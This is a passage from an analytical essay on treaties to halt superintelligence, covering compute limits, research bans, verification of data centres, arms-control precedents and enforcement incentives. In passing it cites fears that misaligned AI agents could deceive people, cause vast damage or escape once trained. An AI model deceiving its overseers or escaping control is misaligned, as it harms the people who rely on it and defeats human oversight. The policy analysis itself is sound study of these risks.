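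The number 16 comes from the limits on training. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small company could therefore exceed the lower limit unnoticed but would have trouble exceeding the upper one. A lower number would be safer, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

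- Training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop.
- Ways to spread training across many places, or to evade the limits.
- Better ways of manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient chips.

An agency would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. It would also ban funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. No court has settled whether that is constitutional.

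Another version of the treaty, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a much wider research clause. It restricts any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI, including the efficiency of running it, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. An engineer who made an existing chatbot cheaper to run could be covered. The November 2025 draft would not restrict that work unless it also advanced AI towards superintelligence or undermined verification. However, deciding whether an idea would "significantly" increase a model's abilities takes judgement, unlike counting chips.

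Safety research would raise the same difficulty. The value of a halt depends on this research, and the 2025 draft permits it unless it also brings superintelligence closer. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. The agency would have to rule on each case, and a strict agency could slow the research that is supposed to end the halt.

The draft encourages specialised research in areas such as drug discovery, and the agency could exempt medical systems even from the top limit. A government that hoped AI would lengthen its citizens' lives would therefore give up less than under a complete ban, but it would still forgo the much larger gains that Bostrom expects from superintelligence.

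### Who decides

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of the treaty. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. Other states could join the Council later if the existing members agreed. Both powers would have to approve every medium-sized training run, so a university in India or France would need Chinese and American consent to train a model well below the 2023 frontier.

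The version in *A Tentative Draft* is closer to the United Nations. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. If its agency does not answer a request to train within 30 days, the developer can normally go ahead. This design would be fairer to smaller countries, but Washington or Beijing could lose a vote on its own AI industry. Scher and colleagues' design gives those two governments, which have the most to lose, a reason to accept it, but all other countries would have grounds to resent it.

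### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within the 10^24 FLOP limit after one year. A training run at the limit *t* years after the treaty began would be equivalent to a run of 10^24 × 3^t FLOP on its first day.

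| Years after signing | Computation that a run at the limit could match | Chips that could match 16 H100s on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.07 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs. So by the fifth year, an ordinary PC could do what the treaty originally allowed only on clusters too small to require registration. Governments would have to monitor home computers or give up the limit. Scher and colleagues don't know whether such monitoring is possible, and they think it would be wrong.

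This is their main reason for restricting research. To keep training from becoming more than ten times as efficient over a 20-year halt, the restrictions would have to slow annual progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 1.12. A single discovery could use up most of that tenfold allowance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

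The technical body can also lower the limits as algorithms improve. In an emergency, its director can lower them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Scher and colleagues present this consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the rules. But it also lets either country block a lower limit. If algorithms are improving, an unchanged limit becomes looser every year.

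A model's abilities can also grow after training. Users may find better ways to prompt it, or let it spend more computation on each answer. A training limit doesn't cover these gains, because the model's parameters don't change. Developers could also train a small, legal model on the answers of a large existing one, and the computation used to train the large model would not count towards the limit. The list of approved methods could exclude this practice, at least for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

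### Whether the draft would still work

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. Their confidence depended partly on their view, as of August 2025, that simply running existing models would not do much to advance AI research. Inspectors would therefore mainly need to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one.

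That is harder to rely on a year later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now thinks AI systems increasingly help build their own successors, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, a data centre that only runs existing models could still be doing banned research. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that such models would require controls on their use, which would be more invasive and might become impossible.

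As a fallback, the draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. In 2025 that clause might have affected few data centres. But if inspectors could not tell an AI answering customers from one designing better AI, the clause could close much of the industry. A treaty signed in late 2026 with the same text might therefore still prevent superintelligence, but the governments that signed it might have to give up much more.

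Miotti's ban on using powerful models looked excessive in 2023 but fits the new situation better. With its limit of 10^24 FLOP, though, it would take away most of the AI that people now use. The 2025 draft could reasonably add a ban on use with a higher limit, covering only models that can do serious AI research. A treaty that lets existing models keep running becomes less safe with each new generation of models.

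### How the halt would end

The 2025 draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues expect a halt of "potentially decades" and suggest conditions for ending it, including these:

- Researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.
- Experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
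- A single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with care.

The draft's explanation states these conditions, but its articles on duration and revision omit them and leave the decision to the Council. Since the Council needs consensus, the halt lasts until the more cautious of the two powers agrees to end it or the other leaves the treaty. In Miotti's draft, the international agency that may lift the limit also does the safety research, so it would be judging its own work.

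The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus" but doesn't name anyone to decide when it exists. The AI Impacts survey found that researchers disagree widely about the risk, so a halt on those terms could last a very long time. Researchers would also have limited evidence, because nobody could test a method for controlling superintelligence on a real one during the halt. The monitored project in Scher and colleagues' last condition is meant to address this problem.

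How long a government would wait depends on its estimate of the danger. On the earlier calculation, which counts only the lives of present citizens, a government that puts the risk at 10 percent should not accept a halt of more than about 12 years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They want a treaty that can last for decades because leaders could always end it early. Before signing, a government that puts the risk at 10 percent would need to be confident that the treaty could be ended early, and the other side's veto gives it reason to doubt this.

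A state could also withdraw. Both drafts copy a standard clause from nuclear treaties that lets a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Miotti asks for six months' notice and an explanation. Scher and colleagues ask for a year's notice, during which the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It remains open to attack if it then tries to build superintelligence. A superpower that thinks its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to give up this hardware before leaving. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that would not rely on its cooperation, such as switches that let each power shut down the other's chips.

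### Chips left over from the halt

Bostrom worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during any halt, so that AI might advance suddenly when the halt ended.

The objection is strong against a cap on training alone, which is close to what Miotti proposed. At the past rate of progress, ten years of unrestricted research would make training about 59,000 times as efficient. The objection is much weaker against the 2025 draft, which restricts the research and lets the Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. If the stock of chips doubled over ten years and training became 12 percent more efficient each year, the largest possible run would have about six times the effective computation of the largest possible run before the halt, a gain that better algorithms alone have produced in under two years.

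Governments could also raise the limit in steps and test the new models at each step. They could not do this if the treaty collapsed and both sides rushed to use whatever chips they had. Scher and colleagues consider destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild before it could attempt superintelligence. They decided against it because the chips are useful for running existing AI and because they are optimistic that inspectors can monitor the chips. Keeping the chips makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes a collapse more dangerous because countries could attempt superintelligence sooner.

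### Pacing without a halt

Many people in the AI industry would rather slow down than stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. He did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he thinks the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He now fears that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

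Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check how the companies train and protect their models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents them from coordinating. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

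This approach has advantages over a moratorium. Researchers would keep getting new models to study, and Amodei calls the current ones an almost endless gold mine of insight. Patients would get new treatments sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The first step also doesn't require a treaty, a ban on research or Beijing's consent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. This is a fair criticism of any model that treats *q* as a constant, but a government cannot tell from it how low care alone can bring the risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice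 and moderate caution will be enough.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it will probably require an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at six months, which is shorter than even a year or two. Amodei would protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and stolen models out of China, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause its research as soon as possible, use the pause to show Beijing that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly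 as it could without losing.

Much of this dispute is about how fast safety research reduces the danger. If it removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years cut a 10 percent risk to 8.1 percent, which barely makes up for the deaths during the delay. At that rate, cutting any risk to a tenth of its starting level would take 22 years. Doing so in two years would require removing 68 percent of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's illustrative rates for the period after AGI arrives are between these, and would leave about half of the risk after two years, with slow progress from then on. A government that began at 10 percent might reasonably go ahead then, but one that began at 50 percent would still face a risk of about 25 percent and have much more reason to want a moratorium.

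Pacing is also hard to write into a treaty. Evaluators can see whether a company follows its stated procedures, but "adequate time" for safety work is no easier to recognise than superintelligence. A compute threshold could help here as well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, on top of the threefold gain from algorithms. If governments froze training runs at their present size and left research alone, only the algorithmic gains would continue. Progress that used to take one year would then take about two years and four months. The additional 16 months or so is within the range Amodei wants, though the delay would be shorter if AI systems were already speeding up the search for better algorithms.

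## How each side could check the other

A government that will halt only if its rival halts needs evidence that the rival has stopped. In the earlier game, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a government would halt only if it thought the chance that its rival had stopped was at least 45 percent, or 90 percent if it considered defeat as bad as extinction.

Checks mostly build confidence by finding nothing. Suppose a government begins with trust *t*, the probability it gives to the rival's compliance, and its checks would catch a cheat with probability *d*. If the checks find nothing and never raise false alarms, its confidence becomes

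t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − d))

The table shows how good the checks have to be.

| Trust before any checks | Detection needed for 45% confidence | For 90% | For 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 69% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 50% | None | 89% | 98% |
| 80% | None | 56% | 92% |

No single method is likely to catch 89 percent of cheating, but a combination might. Three methods that each have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret project would together catch it 87.5 percent of the time, as long as one trick can't defeat them all. Researchers don't know how well the real methods combine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that it is largely unclear how to combine them without creating new weak points.

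*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examined verification methods under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training among many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty must cover the AI used by militaries and intelligence agencies. It concluded that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

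| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of advanced chips | New chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Older chips and secret factories | No international register yet |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres and their rough size | Small sites, and what any site computes | Yes |
| Inspectors in data centres | Extra chips or wiring at a declared site | Undeclared sites and most details of use | Yes for nuclear weapons, not for an AI treaty |
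| Records of what chips did | Banned training on monitored chips | Chips outside the system | Demonstrations and early research |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites and plans | Projects that a state hides well | Yes, but unreliable |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Nvidia designs many of the advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the crucial component, though he called the number speculative. If it is roughly right, inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factories. Huawei's chips would require similar checks inside China.

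Chips already in use are harder to find. Harack and colleagues expect millions to tens of millions of data-centre chips worldwide. If the register missed one in a thousand of ten million chips, 10,000 would be unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit, in about 12 days.

Electricity use might reveal large clusters of AI chips. An H100 uses about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so 10,000 in one place would draw as much as a town. Satellites would probably spot the building, and foreign analysts would ask what the power was for. But if the owner spread the chips over 100 sites, each would use only as much as 100 homes. Scher hopes most companies would obey a domestic law requiring them to report smaller clusters, but concedes that a foreign government would struggle to check whether China, for example,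 had enforced the law. The best consumer graphics cards are another gap in verification, because they are nearly as capable as specialised chips.

Inspectors could visit declared sites to compare the chips and their connections with the register. Harack and colleagues think these visits would reveal few secrets, since a person walking through a data centre sees little beyond what the treaty requires. But inspectors cannot examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they couldn't rule out hidden functions. Occasional inspections would also miss a 12-day training run, so the site would need continuous monitoring between visits.

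### Finding out what the chips did

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and a satellite image doesn't show which they are doing. Inspectors could limit training without seeing the work by restricting communication between chips. During training, groups of chips must repeatedly exchange large updates to the model, but groups that only answer users' questions need to exchange little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 64 chips and allow only slow links between the groups. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such arrangements could make banned training about 100 times as expensive.

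The method reveals nothing about the owner's work, but it could fail if developers learned to train models over slow connections. It also would not stop existing models from doing AI research. Detecting that would require evidence about what each model was working on.

Inspectors could instead ask the owner for a record of each computation and repeat a random sample of the steps. If they repeated 1 percent of the steps and the owner had falsified 300, they would have a 95 percent chance of repeating at least one false step. This keeps the amount of computing needed for checks low. But sampling cannot detect a computation that the owner left out of the record, so inspectors also need to account for all the time the chips were running.

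The record has to come from equipment that both sides trust. New features on the chips would take years to design, manufacture and install in enough data centres, and the other side might suspect that they were there for spying. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices attached to the network, which engineers might design and install with as little as several months of focused work. They caution that nobody knows what this would cost at scale.

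The timing of inspections also matters, because if inspectors check a model only after training, a government can finish a forbidden model before anyone catches it. Late detection might be acceptable for ordinary regulation, but it defeats the purpose of a treaty if the finished model could escape. Harack and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the chips stay locked until inspectors approve the training plan.

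Until these methods are ready, the two powers could switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which is the draft treaty's costly fallback. Inspectors don't need to know anything about AI to confirm that a building has no power.

### Looking for undeclared sites

A government can open every declared site to inspectors and still have a secret one. Proving that no secret site exists is much harder than proving that one does, so states would use satellites, spies and hacking to look for sites the other side hadn't declared.

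A government that finds a violation this way may not be able to use the evidence, because publishing it could expose an agent or show the rival which of its networks was insecure. Scher's answer is the challenge inspection, borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that suspects a secret data centre can ask for inspectors to visit it. If the host refuses, the refusal gives the other parties some evidence, though they still don't know what is inside.

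The treaty could also protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview staff. Governments could set up both measures quickly because they need no new equipment. Harack and colleagues consider them unreliable when the stakes are high, since a state can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep witnesses away from inspectors. These measures would probably work better in private American companies than in a military laboratory in either country.

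### Why research is harder to check

AI chips are easier to track than training methods because they are expensive physical objects that few factories can make. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that one researcher can remember or send abroad, so inspectors could account for every chip in a laboratory and still miss it.

Harack and colleagues argue that controlling algorithms would require controlling the people who invent them, and they think monitoring all the relevant researchers is probably infeasible. Scher calls verification of the research ban a weak point of the MIRI plan. A domestic ban could stop universities and companies from publishing forbidden work or hiring for it openly, which would slow progress. Foreign inspectors could read the published papers, interview well-known researchers and check what large computers were doing. But they would have little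 chance of finding a small government team that published nothing and ran its experiments on a handful of chips.

Better algorithms also let a secret project use fewer chips, which makes it harder for inspectors to find. Inspectors might be confident of finding any secret project with more than 1,000 chips, but a hidden team that makes training ten times as efficient can do with 100 chips what would otherwise take 1,000.

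### Why inspection can make a country less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman concluded that an arms control agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions, so each government keeps arming even if both would prefer an agreement they could check.

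They found support for this in Iraq's weapons programmes, the interwar rivalries and the Cold War. Harack and colleagues describe how Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security services protecting his regime. Obstruction could therefore look like evidence of hidden weapons even when it was meant to hide something else.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe showed in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the severity of the problem depends on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from cargo ships, so a navy can show that it is keeping a treaty without revealing much else. A civilian nuclear programme is harder to tell from a weapons programme, but it occupies dedicated plants, so inspecting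 them reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

Vaynman and Volpe, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspection exposes important secrets. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, is more hopeful about using the agency's methods as a guide for AI.

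A large data centre might serve a bank, a drug company, a university and an army with the same chips. Inspectors looking for a banned training run could learn how much computing the army has available, what it uses AI for, and how the AI company trains its models. The register would also give the rival a list of buildings to attack in a war. If the treaty exempted military areas to avoid these risks, a government could hide a forbidden project there.

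A moratorium avoids part of the difficulty, because it bans certain training whoever does it. Inspectors would only have to decide whether a model's training broke the limits, not whether the model was for military or civilian use. That question is narrower than the one Vaynman and Volpe consider, though answering it could still expose military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require visible differences between military and civilian systems, such as digital watermarks or separate hardware. Such differences might help with later weapons treaties, but a civilian superintelligence could be just as dangerous as a military one.

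### Checking without seeing the data

Cryptography may let inspectors confirm that a computation followed the rules without looking at it. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Trusted hardware at the data centre makes a digital fingerprint of each computation and its data. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data afterwards would produce a mismatch.
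2. The owner later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the data match the fingerprint, then run the inspecting country's tests.
4. Only the result leaves the building. The inspectors don't see the data, and the owner doesn't see the tests.

The tests also need to be secret, because an owner who knew them could design a forbidden project to pass. Harack and colleagues note that earlier work finding AI verification politically infeasible, including *Dual Use Deception*, had not considered such tools. This is a good reply for declared data centres, because inspection gives away far less than Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests if only a "yes" or "no" leaves the building.

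Part of the technology already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one of them, and the code did not reveal that data to the others. The method can rely on confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that protects data while the chip is using it. Harack thinks this is good enough to begin checking commercial AI.

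He doesn't think confidential computing is secure enough for state secrets. Chipmakers designed it for businesses, and he doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Under a treaty, the country with the strongest reason to break the protection would also own the building that housed the chips. The demonstration involved partners who wanted it to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform between rivals. Cryptography also can't reveal anything about undeclared chips.

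### What happened under earlier agreements

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The halt was informal and had no inspectors. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out more than 40 tests in two months. President Kennedy later said it had been preparing secretly for many months.

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, so the other powers knew at once that the halt in testing was over. Preparation for a large AI training run, such as building a data centre, is fairly visible, but the training itself produces no such obvious signal. A country could therefore have ample warning that a rival was able to break a moratorium, but not know whether it had done so.

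In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers went on to conduct most of their tests underground.

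An AI treaty could make the same compromise by limiting large training runs and leaving out research that nobody can detect. Such a treaty might be much easier to sign than the 2025 draft. However, undetected research could eventually make superintelligence possible within the legal limits, while underground tests did not lead to the fallout that the 1963 treaty was meant to prevent.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious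 but learned much of the truth only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

This suggests that a determined state could hide a forbidden AI research programme for years, even with many potential whistleblowers. However, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they did not expect secret violations to threaten their security much. They would presumably search harder for a rival's superintelligence. But they also accepted it because inspections could have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

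The inspections under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, are more encouraging. For decades before that, the two countries had checked nuclear agreements mainly from a distance. Under START, they exchanged detailed lists of missiles and bombers and sent inspectors to compare the lists with what was at the bases. American inspectors also watched the gates of a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk until 2009, much as inspectors might one day watch a chip factory.

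The successor treaty, New START, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check the warhead limit by counting the warheads on a missile, while covers hid the warheads' design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections. The pandemic stopped the visits in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

START shows that rivals can admit inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites and still protect secrets. But New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which are large and have an obvious purpose. An AI treaty would have to cover millions of chips with thousands of ordinary uses. The START inspections also depended on a working relationship between the two governments. If AI inspections broke down, either side might be able to finish a training run within weeks.

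### How much cheating would matter

None of the methods could guarantee that a rival had stopped. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a treaty only has to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. A government can tolerate more uncertainty if a rival's cheating would do it less harm.

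The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that even AGI would probably not let a country defeat a well-armed nuclear rival. If he is right, a country that fell behind would lose less than advocates of racing suppose. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that it could never test as a whole. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons already make it quite secure against invasion by countries with much larger economies.

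This contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that a short lead in superintelligence could make nuclear deterrence useless. If Fearon is right, victory is worth less and defeat is less frightening. In the earlier game, halving both would cut the confidence a state needs from 45 percent to about 23 percent. But Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if an AI could control people's minds, and he says he has no considered view on the danger from AI acting on its own. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, adds in his essay for the collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A president who believed Aschenbrenner would still want close to 90 percent confidence.

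Vaynman and Volpe think that even their cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short and bring a limited advantage. They expect the temptation to cheat to rule out an agreement if the first country to build AGI could eliminate its rivals. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they consider the chance that a cheating country will lose control of what it builds, which Vaynman and Volpe leave out of their conditions. Fairly weak checks may be enough if both governments think that chance is high, but if either thinks it is low, the treaty needs monitoring that engineers have not yet built.

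## Keeping signatories in and outsiders from building

Monitoring can show a government that its rival has cheated, but no world police force exists to stop the rival. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) argued that because no third party can enforce environmental treaties, they have to enforce themselves. Each country must find it better to join and comply than to stay out or cheat.

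Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, defined a self-enforcing treaty as one in which outsiders do not want to change what they are doing, members do not want to change their obligations, and no country wants to join or leave. A treaty therefore has to deal with countries that stay out as well as members that cheat, as Barrett (2008) stressed in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. If it punished only members, a government that wanted to build superintelligence could escape punishment by not signing.

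### Penalties for a partner who doubts the danger

In the earlier game, a government that estimates the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent gains 0.58 by building while its rival halts, on a scale where victory is worth 1 and extinction is worth −20. Verification alone will not make such a government comply with a treaty, but a penalty might. The condition below extends that game and does not come from a published model.

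Suppose that other states catch a secret project in time with probability *d*, stop it and impose a penalty that costs the cheat *K*. With probability 1 − *d* the project finishes. Cheating is then worth

(1 − d)((1 − q)V − qD) − dK

and it does not pay if

K > ((1 − d)/d) × ((1 − q)V − qD)

If *q* is 2 percent, *V* is 1, *D* is 20 and *d* is 80 percent, *K* need only exceed 0.145, about a seventh of the value of victory. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for three governments, all with *D* at 20.

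| Chance of being stopped in time (*d*) | Sees a 2% risk, *V* = 1 | Sees no risk, *V* = 1 | Sees a 2% risk, *V* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.32 | 4 | 37.6 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 1 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 0.145 | 0.25 | 2.35 |
| 95% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

Even a government that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe would keep the treaty if breaking it carried an 80 percent chance of being stopped, and being stopped meant losing a quarter of the value of victory. So a treaty can survive if one member does not share the others' fear. Penalties have limits, though, because deterring an ambitious government with only a 20 percent chance of being stopped would take a penalty nearly twice as bad as extinction.

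The words "in time" are essential because a state that finishes a superintelligence and keeps control of it may be too powerful for anyone to punish, and if it loses control, there may be nobody left to punish it. Late detection is therefore no more useful than no detection. The governments that receive the evidence also have to act on it quickly. If inspectors notice 90 percent of secret projects but governments act soon enough in only half of those cases, *d* is 45 percent, and the necessary penalty rises from 0.06 to 0.71.

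The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then approves a surprise inspection, the state has another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but together they take up about half of the 12 days in which 10,000 missing chips could complete a training run ten times the legal limit.

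To be deterred, a country must also believe that others will impose the penalty. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that they will, the penalty in the first example has to be 1.45 instead of 0.145. It has some reason for doubt, because sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and those countries may prefer to forgive the offence and resume trade. One of Barrett's 1994 models therefore includes only punishments that members would still want to carry out after someone had cheated. In both of Barrett's models, treaties achieve little if many countries share the resource.

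A small number of countries can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. How small the number must be depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. The United States and China lead the field by a wide margin, so a treaty on superintelligence could begin with those two countries.

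### When everyone knows where the catastrophe begins

Barrett's 2013 paper offers more hope for treaties against catastrophes. If countries know exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster, and the disaster would be far worse than the cost of avoiding it, each will do its share as long as the others do. Countries then face a coordination problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

Barrett illustrates this with an experiment in which each of six players had €40. Unless the group paid €120 into a common fund, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever money they had left. Under a treaty, each player would pay €20. If one refused, the other five would do best to pay €16.80 each and leave the refuser to cover the remaining €36, since even a selfish player would pay that much to avoid the likely loss. The refuser would end up with €4 instead of €20, so no player would have a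 reason to leave the treaty. In the actual experiment, the players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

Doubt about where the disaster begins removes this incentive. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much doubt is needed to do this. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each version of a game. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but everyone in the group lost €15 if it bought too few. Before buying, the students announced how many chips they would buy, but these pledges were not binding.

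| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that avoided it for certain | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None | 18% |

In theory, results should have differed sharply between the second and third rows. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lay in a range of ten chips, each chip cut the chance of disaster by a tenth, which was worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of 20 it was worth only €0.75, so a selfish player would stop buying. The six groups in the second row that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so.

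A warning might help if it arrives before the disaster. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play in groups of six over ten rounds, with ten groups in each version. When players knew that the threshold for averting disaster was $120, 90 percent of groups paid that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent did. Telling groups halfway through that the range had narrowed to $84–156 raised the share to 40 percent, and narrowing it to $108–132 raised it to 70 percent. With so few groups, even the larger improvement could have been chance. Only a fifth of the groups given the narrower range paid the $132 needed to be completely safe.

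Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments, but the theory behind their behaviour applies to both.

### When nobody knows which training run is fatal

If governments knew that training runs above 10^27 FLOP would kill everyone and that smaller ones were harmless, a government that wanted to live would stay below that threshold without any threat of punishment. But nobody knows of such a threshold, so a government considering a larger run sees some chance of disaster, perhaps 2 percent, and has to weigh it against what it could gain.

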